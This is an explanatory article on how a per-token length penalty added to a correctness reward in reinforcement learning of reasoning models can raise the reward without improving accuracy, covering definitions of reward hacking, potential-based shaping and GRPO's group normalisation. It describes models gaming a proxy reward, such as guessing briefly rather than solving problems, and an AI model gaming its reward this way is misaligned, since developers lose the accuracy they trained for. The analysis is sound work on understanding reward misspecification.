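# Over-optimisation of a shaped reward: how a length penalty added to a 0/1 correctness reward can be maximised without improving correctness

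## The reward, the penalty and the purpose of the training

In machine learning, over-optimisation of a shaped reward means that training raises the score the algorithm maximises while the quality the developers care about stays the same or gets worse. This can happen with language models that work through problems step by step, when developers reward correct answers and subtract a little for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes. The total reward can rise because more answers are correct, or only because the answers are shorter.

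### Training on problems with checkable answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often totalling thousands of tokens, before it gives a final answer. Developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a score. For this they need problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea of "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

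The training repeats a short loop:

1. The training program draws a problem and samples several answers to it from the model. Each answer, with its reasoning, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, used groups of 16.
2. A checker finds the final answer in each rollout and compares it with the known one. In the set-up of *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model puts its final answer in a marked box so that the program can find it. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
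3. The algorithm compares the scores within the group and adjusts the model's parameters, so that the better rollouts become more probable and the worse ones less so.
4. The program goes on to other problems. Lee and colleagues trained for 1,200 steps.

Without showing the model how to reason, training makes any habits that occur in high-scoring rollouts more common, whether or not they caused the high scores. Over many rounds, this raises the average score on the training problems, which is the only thing the algorithm optimises.

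### Why developers penalise length

A 0/1 score takes no account of length. As Lee and colleagues point out, a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 2,000. The simplest remedy is to subtract something for each token:

R = c − λL

In this formula, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the rollout in tokens, and λ is the penalty coefficient, the reward lost per token. Lee and colleagues compare eleven rewards, including this one, which they write as c minus 0.3 times the share of the token limit that the rollout uses. They also add a separate reward for correct formatting. If the limit were 10,000 tokens, λ would be 0.00003. Without the formatting reward, a correct rollout would then score 0.94 at 2,000 tokens and 0.76 at 8,000, and a wrong rollout of 2,000 tokens would score −0.06.

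Some developers apply the penalty only to correct rollouts. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give this reward as 1 minus a small factor times the length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one, so shortening a wrong rollout does not raise its reward.

The most obvious reason for a length penalty is money, because every token takes computation. Longer responses also keep the user waiting. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys work on "overthinking", in which models produce long and redundant reasoning even for trivial questions. The studies it covers find that longer reasoning does not consistently improve the answers.

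Training itself can encourage rambling. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* explains that longer outputs sometimes earn a higher reward or slightly raise the chance of success, so length grows even where the answers are not really better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the reward also scored the reasoning steps against a set of criteria. Without a length penalty, the length of the responses exploded, and correctness did not improve to match. In the same experiments, however, plain GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, the main algorithm for training of this kind) drove the responses towards zero length, also without a penalty.

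A length penalty can also reduce the number of answers cut off by the token limit. Developers cap the length of a rollout, and an answer that reaches the cap before stating a result scores 0, however sound its reasoning, because the checker has nothing to match. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a report on models trained to make decisions, gives figures for a penalty that applies only above a budget of 3,072 tokens. With the penalty, about a tenth of the reasoning traces failed to finish within the 4,096-token limit, compared with about a third without it. But removing the penalty also made traces 40% longer and raised accuracy on the paired test decisions to 61.7%, presumably because some of the reasoning that the penalty had removed was useful.

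### Proxy, objective and "reward hacking"

The true objective is what the developers want the training to improve. Here it means the share of problems outside the training set that the model answers correctly, unless the developers say otherwise. The proxy reward is the number that the algorithm maximises, here c − λL. A shaping term is an extra reward or penalty, such as the length penalty, that developers add to guide the training towards the true objective.

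*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it does not rank outputs in the order the developers would. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The penalised reward can be misspecified in this sense. If the developers care only about correctness, they value a short correct answer and a long one equally, but the reward scores the short one higher. More seriously, a model that solves fewer problems with much shorter answers can have a higher average reward than a model that solves more.

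The penalty is not the only possible source of the gap between the proxy and the true objective, because the 0/1 check is a proxy too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes matching final answers as simple but brittle, since a model may solve a problem correctly and write the answer in a different format. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer also ignores the steps that led to it, so a lucky guess or a made-up derivation can score full marks. The training problems are also only a sample, and a model can pick up habits that suit them but fail on others. The check can still be useful, since by the textbook's standard a reward need not be perfect, only reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task. But the proxy and the true objective can diverge even when λ is zero, so attributing the gap to the penalty requires a comparable run without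 one.

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true objective stays flat or falls. The term applies whether or not the model found a clever trick, and whether or not the developers foresaw the result. It differs from collapse, the word Lee and colleagues use for a sudden and severe drop in both answer length and accuracy. The proxy reward may also fall during a collapse, in which case the algorithm is failing to maximise even the proxy.

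"Reward hacking" is harder to define, because writers use the term in several ways. Laidlaw opens the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the stock example, a boat-racing game in which the boat collects points and does not finish its laps. Almost everyone would call that hacking. A model that writes shorter answers under a length penalty is a less clear case, since the developers added the penalty to get shorter answers.

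Under a strict definition, shorter answers alone are not reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reserves the term for an agent that exploits flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in its reward function, and the length penalty was meant to shorten answers. A model that guesses instead of working problems out, because guesses are short, comes much closer to meeting the definition.

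Other definitions depend only on the outcome, not on whether it is surprising. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking as what occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that reward functions of practical interest almost never meet this condition. We therefore learn little about any particular training run from the fact that c − λL is hackable in their sense.

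Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition based only on outcome is too broad. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward would meet such a definition, because the true reward would fall, even though the negative was never a reasonable proxy. They therefore require that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy (here, the model before this training), and that optimising the proxy leave the true reward below what that policy achieved.

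The length-penalised reward usually passes the correlation test. If we treat each complete answer as one action and take correctness as the true reward, the covariance of R with c is Var(c) − λ·Cov(c, L). This is positive whenever the model gets some answers right and some wrong, and the correct ones are on average no longer than the wrong ones. If the correct answers are longer, it is still positive when λ is small enough. But the definition also requires the model to end up worse than it started, which excludes many real cases. If accuracy stays flat while the reward climbs, the run is over-optimisation but not reward hacking under this definition.

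The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two phenomena that deserve separate names. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" is when a model gets high reward in training through any strategy that the developers would have preferred the reward not to favour, even a trivial habit such as overusing a particular word. "Task gaming" is when a model cheats on a task it was instructed to do, whatever training produced the habit. Unwanted shortening under a length penalty can be misspecified-reward exploitation without being task gaming, because a model that answers too briefly isn't necessarily cheating.

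### The penalty as a means or as an end

The choice of word matters less than why the developers wanted short answers, which the formula does not specify. If they wanted brevity for its own sake, flat accuracy with fewer tokens is a success, because the model solves the same problems for less money. But if they used the penalty only as a means to better answers, hoping that less rambling would leave fewer mistakes and unfinished solutions, the same result is a failure, because the reward rose without the answers improving.

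Much of the literature treats brevity as a goal in itself, or at least as half of the goal. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the length penalty as a soft constraint that balances accuracy against token efficiency. Zhu and Li name accuracy and the number of tokens as the field's two primary measures, and give the aim as reducing length while maintaining accuracy. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a correct-only penalty and tested it on a 2025 mathematics competition only to check that its ability had not dropped. Lower compute is also a selling point. The abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts a claim of three to four times less inference compute than many comparable models beside its claim about reasoning, although compute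 depends on a model's architecture as well as on the length of its answers.

One measure in use sets an explicit exchange rate between the two goods. Peng and colleagues report an efficiency score that takes the fraction of tokens saved relative to the base model, adds three times any relative gain in accuracy, and subtracts five times any relative loss. Their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, show how much hangs on it. These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

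| Version of the model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.0% | 6,612 | 0.00 |
| Trained with no length term | 68.1% | 6,061 | 0.23 |
| Trained with a linear length penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 0.25 |

In the table, the penalised run is slightly better than the run without a penalty for a developer who wants a high efficiency score, but worse for one who wants more correct answers. Its accuracy did not improve on the untrained baseline and was 3.5 points below that of the run without a penalty. The two runs used different, though related, training algorithms, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

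Developers who want shorter answers can still set the penalty wrongly, because the coefficient λ determines how much accuracy the training can trade for brevity. At λ = 0.00003, saving 1,000 tokens per answer offsets a loss of three percentage points of accuracy. If the developers would give up at most one point for that saving, the reward is still a proxy for what they want, and the training can still over-optimise it. It is sensible to write down the acceptable trade before the run starts, because afterwards almost any outcome can be described as the intended one.

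Suppose that, before training, a model solves 60 of 100 problems and writes an average of 5,000 tokens per answer. With λ at 0.00003, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. After training, it solves the same 60 problems but writes an average of 3,000 tokens per answer, which raises its average reward to 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. The average would also have been 0.51 if the model had learned to solve six more problems and its answers had stayed the same length, so the final reward doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes. If the model's answers had become shorter but it could no longer solve three of the original 60 problems, its average reward would have been 0.48, which is still higher than before training.

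## How the penalty changes which behaviour scores best

A model that solves fewer problems but writes much less can still earn a higher average reward. The formula c − λL determines when this happens and which behaviour scores best, regardless of the training algorithm. If accuracy falls even when a perfect optimiser finds the behaviour with the highest average reward, the objective is the cause, and a better algorithm would not help.

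### The best length for one problem

Take a single problem, and let p(L) be the chance that the model answers it correctly when it writes L tokens. The expected reward is

p(L) − λL

One more token costs λ and raises the chance of a correct answer by p′(L), the slope of the curve at that length. As long as the slope is greater than λ, the extra token earns more than it costs. On a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off, the reward is therefore highest where

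p′(L) = λ

If the slope is below λ from the first token onward, any reasoning lowers the expected reward, so the best length is 0. The model still needs a few tokens to state an answer, so a length of 0 here means guessing without reasoning.

When the length that maximises the penalised reward is above 0, accuracy is still rising with length at that point. A perfect optimiser of the penalised reward therefore gives answers shorter than the most accurate length. It loses little accuracy if the curve has nearly levelled off at the length it chooses.

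Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, in which case p(L) peaks and then declines. If a model's answers start out longer than the peak length, shortening them at first raises both accuracy and reward. Once they are shorter than the peak length, accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising, until the slope of p(L) reaches λ. Skalse and colleagues' general sketch of reward hacking has the same two phases, with the true reward rising and then falling while the proxy keeps rising. An early gain in accuracy under a length penalty is therefore no evidence that further shortening will preserve accuracy.

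### What a correct answer is worth in tokens

A correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts λ, so the penalty for 1/λ tokens cancels out the reward for one correct answer. That is 10,000 tokens at λ = 0.0001 and about 33,000 at λ = 0.00003. At λ = 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues tested a reward that subtracts 0.3 times the fraction of the token limit used, so the reward for one correct answer equals the penalty for about 3.3 answers of the maximum length.

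A length penalty can make an immediate guess score better on average than working through a problem, even when every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The reward used by Lee and colleagues ranks answers this way, since a correct answer at the token limit still scores 0.7 and a wrong one cannot score above 0 (leaving aside their formatting reward). But a longer attempt uses more tokens and may still fail. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens scores 0.2, which is better than any wrong answer. If attempts of that length succeed only a quarter of the time, though, their average reward is 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.55, while an immediate wrong guess scores about 0.

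On a problem that the model cannot solve, p(L) is 0 at every length. Unless the penalty applies only to correct answers, the expected reward is −λL, and the model can increase it only by shortening its response. By itself, this shortening saves tokens without reducing accuracy, because the model had no correct answers to lose.

When the model can't tell in advance which problems it can't solve, those problems also reduce the best length for the ones it can. Suppose that a share u of the problems is unsolvable, and that the model spends the same number of tokens, L, on every problem. The expected reward becomes (1 − u)p(L) − λL, and the best length is where p′(L) = λ/(1 − u). If half of the problems are unsolvable, the best length is the same as if all of them were solvable and the penalty were twice as large.

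*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes a general problem with rewards of this form. The length term is a second source of reward that the model can earn without doing the task, so extreme brevity becomes "an attractive shortcut independent of task success".

### An easy problem and a hard one

A made-up curve shows how large the effect can be:

p(L) = a(1 − exp(−L/τ))

Here a is the highest accuracy the model can reach on the problem, and τ is the number of tokens that sets how slowly it gets there. After τ tokens the model has reached 63% of its ceiling, and after 3τ tokens 95%. The slope is (a/τ)·exp(−L/τ). Setting it equal to λ gives the best length, and putting that length back into the curve gives the accuracy:

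best length = τ·ln(a/(τλ))

accuracy at that length = a − τλ

Both formulas hold when a is greater than τλ. Otherwise the best length is 0. The second formula is more useful because it shows directly how far the penalty lowers accuracy at the best length, which is τλ below the model's ceiling. Problems where accuracy rises slowly with more reasoning have a large τ and lose the most accuracy.

Now take an easy problem with a = 0.95 and τ = 500, and a hard one with a = 0.3 and τ = 4,000. Before training, the model writes 3,000 tokens on the easy problem and 8,000 on the hard one. With λ = 0.0001, the figures are:

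| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before training | 3,000 | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| Accuracy before training | 94.8% | 25.9% | 60.4% |
| Reward before training | 0.65 | −0.54 | 0.05 |
| Best length | 1,472 | 0 | 736 |
| Accuracy at the best length | 90.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Reward at the best length | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The average reward rises from 0.05 to 0.38 while the average accuracy falls by about 15 percentage points. More than four-fifths of the gain in reward comes from the hard problem, on which the model no longer gets anything right. On that problem, even the first token of reasoning adds accuracy at a rate of only 0.3/4,000 = 0.000075 per token, which is less than the penalty per token, λ, so every token lowers the expected reward. On the easy problem, the model uses about half as many tokens and loses under five points of accuracy, which many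 developers would accept.

Before training, the model used about 31,000 tokens on the hard problem for each correct answer, while the reward allows 10,000. For developers who care only about correctness, the result is over-optimisation.

A smaller coefficient changes the picture:

| λ | Tokens worth one correct answer | Best length, easy | Best length, hard | Average accuracy | Average reward, before → best |
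|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,472 | 0 | 45.0% | 0.05 → 0.38 |
| 0.00003 | 33,333 | 2,074 | 3,665 | 55.8% | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 2,624 | 8,060 | 60.3% | 0.549 → 0.549 |

At λ = 0.00001 almost nothing changes. The easy answers get a little shorter, the hard ones get a little longer, and average accuracy drops by a tenth of a point. At λ = 0.00003 the model still works on the hard problem, but it uses less than half the tokens and its accuracy there falls from 26% to 18%. Once λ reaches 0.000075, the model stops working on the hard problem.

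The example lets the model pick a separate length for each problem, which assumes that it can tell the easy problem from the hard one. If it had to write the same number of tokens on both, the highest average reward at λ = 0.0001 would be 0.35, at a length of about 1,280 tokens. Average accuracy would be 48%, with accuracy on the hard problem remaining at about 8% and accuracy on the easy one falling to 88%.

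The calculation also assumes that the curves stay fixed, which is more questionable. Training might teach the model to reason more compactly, so that it needs fewer tokens for the same accuracy. If τ halves for both problems, the best lengths at λ = 0.0001 are about 910 and 810 tokens, with accuracies of 92.5% and 10%, an average of 51%. More compact reasoning recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the model is still less accurate than before training.

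By this calculation, a small enough coefficient does almost no harm. But in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, additive length penalties lowered the task reward at every coefficient shown. Those coefficients may have been too large for the problems, or the training algorithm may have added to the drop.

### Shaping terms that cannot change the ranking

Developers ran into the same problem long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent gained reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost none when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

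In the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example of a badly shaped reward. Each move scores −1, and reaching the goal scores 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction makes a forward move worth 2, while a move back still scores −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and an agent that keeps repeating this eventually collects more than it would by finishing.

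The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent moves back. Klassen gives each position a potential, a number that rises from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 along the path to the goal. The shaping term for a move is the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. A move forward still scores 2, but a move back now scores −4. The round trip therefore scores −2, as it did without the bonus.

The slides are about a paper of the same name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping terms of this kind never change which behaviour is optimal. For a language model the proof is short. The state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and each new token leads to a new state. When the answer is complete, the model moves to an end state that is the same for every answer. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state,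 and let the shaping term for each step be Φ(next state) − Φ(state). Over an answer of L tokens, the terms add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_L)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining sum depends only on the prompt s₀ and the end state that all answers share. Every answer to the prompt therefore gains or loses the same amount, regardless of its length or correctness. This leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, as well as the ranking of any two models by their average reward.

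Klassen also gives the general proof, which covers random environments and later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The shaping term is then γΦ(next state) − Φ(state). The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(state) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the problem with the shaping term. The term therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(state), so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the value of any policy (a way of choosing actions), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

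A length penalty fails the condition because it adds up to −λL, which differs from one answer to the next. It would meet the condition if it were derived from a potential Φ equal to −λ times the number of tokens written so far, and 0 at the end state. Each token would still reduce the reward by λ, but the last step would raise the potential from −λL back to 0, adding λL to the reward. The total penalty would then be zero for every answer, so a short answer would score no higher than an equally correct long one.

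Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, apply this line of work to training on checkable answers. Their shaping term is a process reward, which scores each line of the model's reasoning. They examined about 84,000 answers to 5,750 prompts, with each line of an answer labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor, and added these labels to the reward for a correct result. They found that 44.8% of the answers were correct but did not have the highest total for their prompt, while 3.2% were wrong but had the highest total. Long, plausible reasoning that reached a wrong result could score higher than a correct answer, so here the shaping term favoured length.

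One of their corrections subtracts the average line score of an answer from the score of each line in it. The scores then add up to 0 for every answer, and both kinds of error disappear from the data. This tested the incentives in a dataset, and doesn't show how a model would have behaved in training. The same correction would cancel a length penalty, because every token scores −λ, the average is also −λ, and the difference is 0. Developers who want the reward to favour short answers therefore need a term that changes the ranking, and they have to control the change by other means.

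An added term that changes the best behaviour in some tasks may leave it unchanged in others. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added term may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

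If training could make the model produce any text at all, the best policy under the reward c − λL would be to write the correct answer immediately, with no reasoning. This policy would be perfectly accurate and earn almost the full reward. The length penalty conflicts with accuracy because a real model needs intermediate steps to find the answer, a limit described by the curve p(L).

### When two rewards disagree

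The theorem identifies terms that are always safe. For the others, Skalse and colleagues define what it means for two rewards to conflict. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

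The example of the easy and the hard problem gives such a pair. Let π′ be the wordy policy that the model had before training, and π the terse policy that scores best at λ = 0.0001. The wordy policy has an accuracy of 60% and an average proxy reward of 0.05, while the terse policy has an accuracy of 45% and an average proxy reward of 0.38. In general, a terse policy that is less accurate than a wordy one by Δp and shorter by ΔL tokens scores higher on the proxy whenever Δp is less than λΔL.

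This can happen at any positive λ. Even at λ = 0.00001, shortening the answers to the easy problem from 3,000 to 2,624 tokens lowers accuracy by about 0.26 percentage points but reduces the length penalty by the equivalent of about 0.38 points. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, though the loss of accuracy is far too small to matter.

The definition also applies in reverse. If the developers value brevity at the rate λ, then c − λL is the true reward and correctness alone is the proxy. Training on correctness alone could produce a slightly more accurate model whose answers are so much longer that the developers would prefer the old one.

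Skalse and colleagues' finding that practical rewards are almost always hackable applies when the set of policies contains every possible one, including those that choose actions at random. Two rewards then avoid conflict only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. An average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and policies can mix behaviours in any proportion, so a small shift that raises one sum and lowers the other nearly always exists. A potential-based term avoids conflict because it leaves every ranking unchanged. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, call the condition for avoiding conflict very restrictive.

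With a finite set of policies, a proxy can differ more from the true reward and still be harmless, as long as its errors are too small to reverse the true order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that counts every room as 1 never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

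The same reasoning works for a length penalty. Suppose developers are choosing among a few trained models. Their accuracies are either equal or at least one percentage point apart, and their average answer lengths differ by no more than 5,000 tokens. Any λ below 0.01/5,000 = 0.000002 then preserves the order by accuracy and only breaks ties in favour of shorter answers. With such a λ, the reward for one correct answer exceeds the penalty for 500,000 tokens. Most developers who want noticeably shorter answers will need a larger penalty, and will have to accept some risk that it ranks a less accurate model above a more accurate one.

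### Where the ranking stops being informative

Two rewards can conflict without training ever reaching a policy where the conflict matters. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes and ask only whether increasing the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward. They concede that this is conservative, and do not settle when a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

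The theorem of Ng and colleagues has a similar limit, because it concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it, quickly or at all. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and make the agent waste time exploring useless states, even though the best policy is unchanged. A good potential speeds up learning. Klassen notes that learning would become easy if each state's potential equalled the highest total reward obtainable from there, but anyone who knew those values would already have solved the problem.

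Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a learner that keeps an estimate of the value of each action, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting from different estimates without those rewards. The shaping can speed up learning, or slow it down if the potential is poor, without changing which behaviour scores best. It has neither effect on an algorithm that compares only the total rewards of answers to the same prompt, because it adds the same constant to every total and the constant cancels out.

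A perfect optimiser can reduce the length and accuracy of answers to a hard problem to zero, as in the example, but only if doing so raises the proxy reward. If the proxy reward also falls, the collapse must come from how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

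## How comparison within a group enlarges the penalty

GRPO rescales the differences between the rewards in a group. When the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, this rescaling makes a tiny length penalty count as much as correctness does in other groups. A small λ in the reward c − λL can therefore have a large effect on training.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO gives each of the G rollouts in a group an advantage:

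advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the rewards in the group.
2. Subtract the average from each reward. The differences add up to 0, so unless all the rewards are equal, some are positive and some are negative.
3. Square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. This is the standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the rewards are.
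4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation.

The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

With a plain 0/1 reward, the advantage can take only two values within a group. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, give these as (1 − μ)/σ for correct rollouts and −μ/σ for wrong ones, where μ is the share of correct rollouts and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) points out that all the wrong rollouts get the same advantage regardless of their quality. Their length makes no difference either. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the group mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

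Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squares of the advantages average exactly 1 in any group whose rewards differ at all. A group whose rewards differ by only a thousandth of a point therefore has as much weight in the update as a group that contains both right and wrong answers.

Some implementations divide the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G in step 3. This makes the advantages about 13% smaller in a group of 4 and 3% smaller in a group of 16, but doesn't change their signs. The figures below use G unless otherwise noted.

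### When every answer is wrong

Suppose the model writes four wrong rollouts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. With λ = 0.0001, their rewards are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

With λ = 0.00001, the rewards are ten times closer together, but so are the differences from the mean and the standard deviation. The advantages are the same as before. In general, for a group of wrong answers,

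advantage = −λ(L − L̄) / (λσ_L) = −(L − L̄) / σ_L

where L̄ is the average length in the group and σ_L is the standard deviation of the lengths. The coefficient λ cancels out.

| λ | Standard deviation of the rewards | Advantage of the 2,000-token rollout without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.224 | +0.30 | +1.34 |
| 0.00003 | 0.067 | +0.09 | +1.34 |
| 0.00001 | 0.022 | +0.03 | +1.34 |
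| 0.000001 | 0.002 | +0.003 | +1.34 |

With the division, a λ of 0.000001 pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers as hard as a λ a hundred times larger, even though in the earlier example a value that small only broke ties between equally accurate models. Without the division, the signal shrinks along with λ, as developers would expect. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

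The cancellation is not quite exact in practice, because many implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *APR* (2026), which proposes a penalty on redundant reasoning, notes that the coefficient loses its influence when the spread caused by the length term is much larger than ε. The spread is nearly always that large. In this example, with ε at 0.0001, λ would have to fall to 0.000000045 before ε halved the advantages.

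The effect can be more extreme in a larger group. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts reach the token limit without finishing, and the other gives a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens. The quick wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87, and the others get −0.26 each. A single correct answer among 15 wrong ones also gets +3.87 under a plain 0/1 reward, so the update reinforces a quick wrong answer to one problem as strongly as the only correct answer to another.

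The standard form of GRPO adds to this effect by averaging over the tokens of each rollout. In the group of four, the 2,000-token and 8,000-token rollouts have advantages of equal size and opposite sign, but the shorter rollout's advantage is spread over a quarter as many tokens. The update therefore pushes each of its tokens up four times as strongly as it pushes each token of the longer rollout down.

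### When every answer is right

If the same four rollouts were all correct, each reward would be 1 − λL. Subtracting the mean would cancel the 1, so the advantages would again be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training would make the answers of 6,000 and 8,000 tokens less probable even though they are correct.

When all the answers in a group are correct but differ in length, some must get negative advantages, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* makes this point about correct answers of above-average length. Developers may want this on an easy problem, since the shorter answers are also right. But they set λ to control how strongly training favours short answers, and in these groups λ doesn't control that.

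Applying the length penalty only to correct answers solves the problem for groups in which every answer is wrong, because every reward, and therefore every advantage, is then 0. The problem remains in groups in which every answer is correct, because their rewards still differ only by the length penalty.

Another algorithm, DAPO, leaves out groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. *APR* recommends it because correctness then accounts for most of the spread in rewards in every remaining group. The filter must check correctness rather than total reward, because the length penalty makes total rewards differ even when all the answers are right or all are wrong. A filter that removed only groups with identical total rewards would therefore keep nearly all of these groups.

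### How often length alone decides the update

If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that all G of them are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The chance that all are right is p^G. For groups of 16:

| Chance of solving the problem | All 16 wrong | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | about 0 |
| 10% | 19% | about 0 |
| 20% | 2.8% | about 0 |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
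| 70% | about 0 | 0.3% |
| 95% | about 0 | 44% |

Smaller groups are more likely to contain only wrong answers. With groups of 8, the size Peng and colleagues used, the chance of this is 66% when each answer has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct.

Lee and colleagues calculate the 2.8% figure by supposing that accuracy may drop to about 20% on hard problems, such as those at the hardest level of a well-known mathematics benchmark. Before training, however, their model solved 78.4% of the problems at that level. If it had a 78% chance of solving each one, all-wrong groups would almost never occur. They do occur because a 78% average can include some problems that the model nearly always solves and others that it nearly always fails.

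The spread of difficulty therefore matters more than the average accuracy. Suppose a model has an average accuracy of 70% on each of two training sets. In the first set, it has a 70% chance of solving every problem, and length alone determines the advantages in about 0.3% of groups. In the second, it has a 98% chance on 70% of the problems and a 5% chance on the rest. About 51% of the groups then contain only correct answers and 13% contain only wrong ones, so length alone determines the advantages in about 64% of groups.

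If correct solutions to a problem with a 5% success rate tend to be longer than wrong ones, the model should write more. Groups with at least one correct answer push the length up, but all-wrong groups push it down. If each update changes a rollout's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, the average length changes in proportion to the group average of advantage times length.

In an all-wrong group this average is −σ_L. In a group with a share μ of correct answers, it is about √(μ(1 − μ)) times how much longer the correct answers are than the wrong ones, when λ is very small. With groups of 16 weighted by how often they occur, the mixed groups give an upward push on length of about 0.155 times that difference, and the all-wrong groups give a downward push of about 0.44σ_L. If σ_L is 2,236 tokens, as in the group of four, the answers get shorter unless the correct ones are roughly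 6,000 tokens longer than the wrong ones.

Without the division by the standard deviation, the break-even difference would be λσ_L²/(p(1 − p)), or about 100 tokens at λ = 0.000001. The calculation leaves out the averaging over tokens and GRPO's limits on each update, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between 100 and 6,000 tokens is far too large for these omissions to explain.

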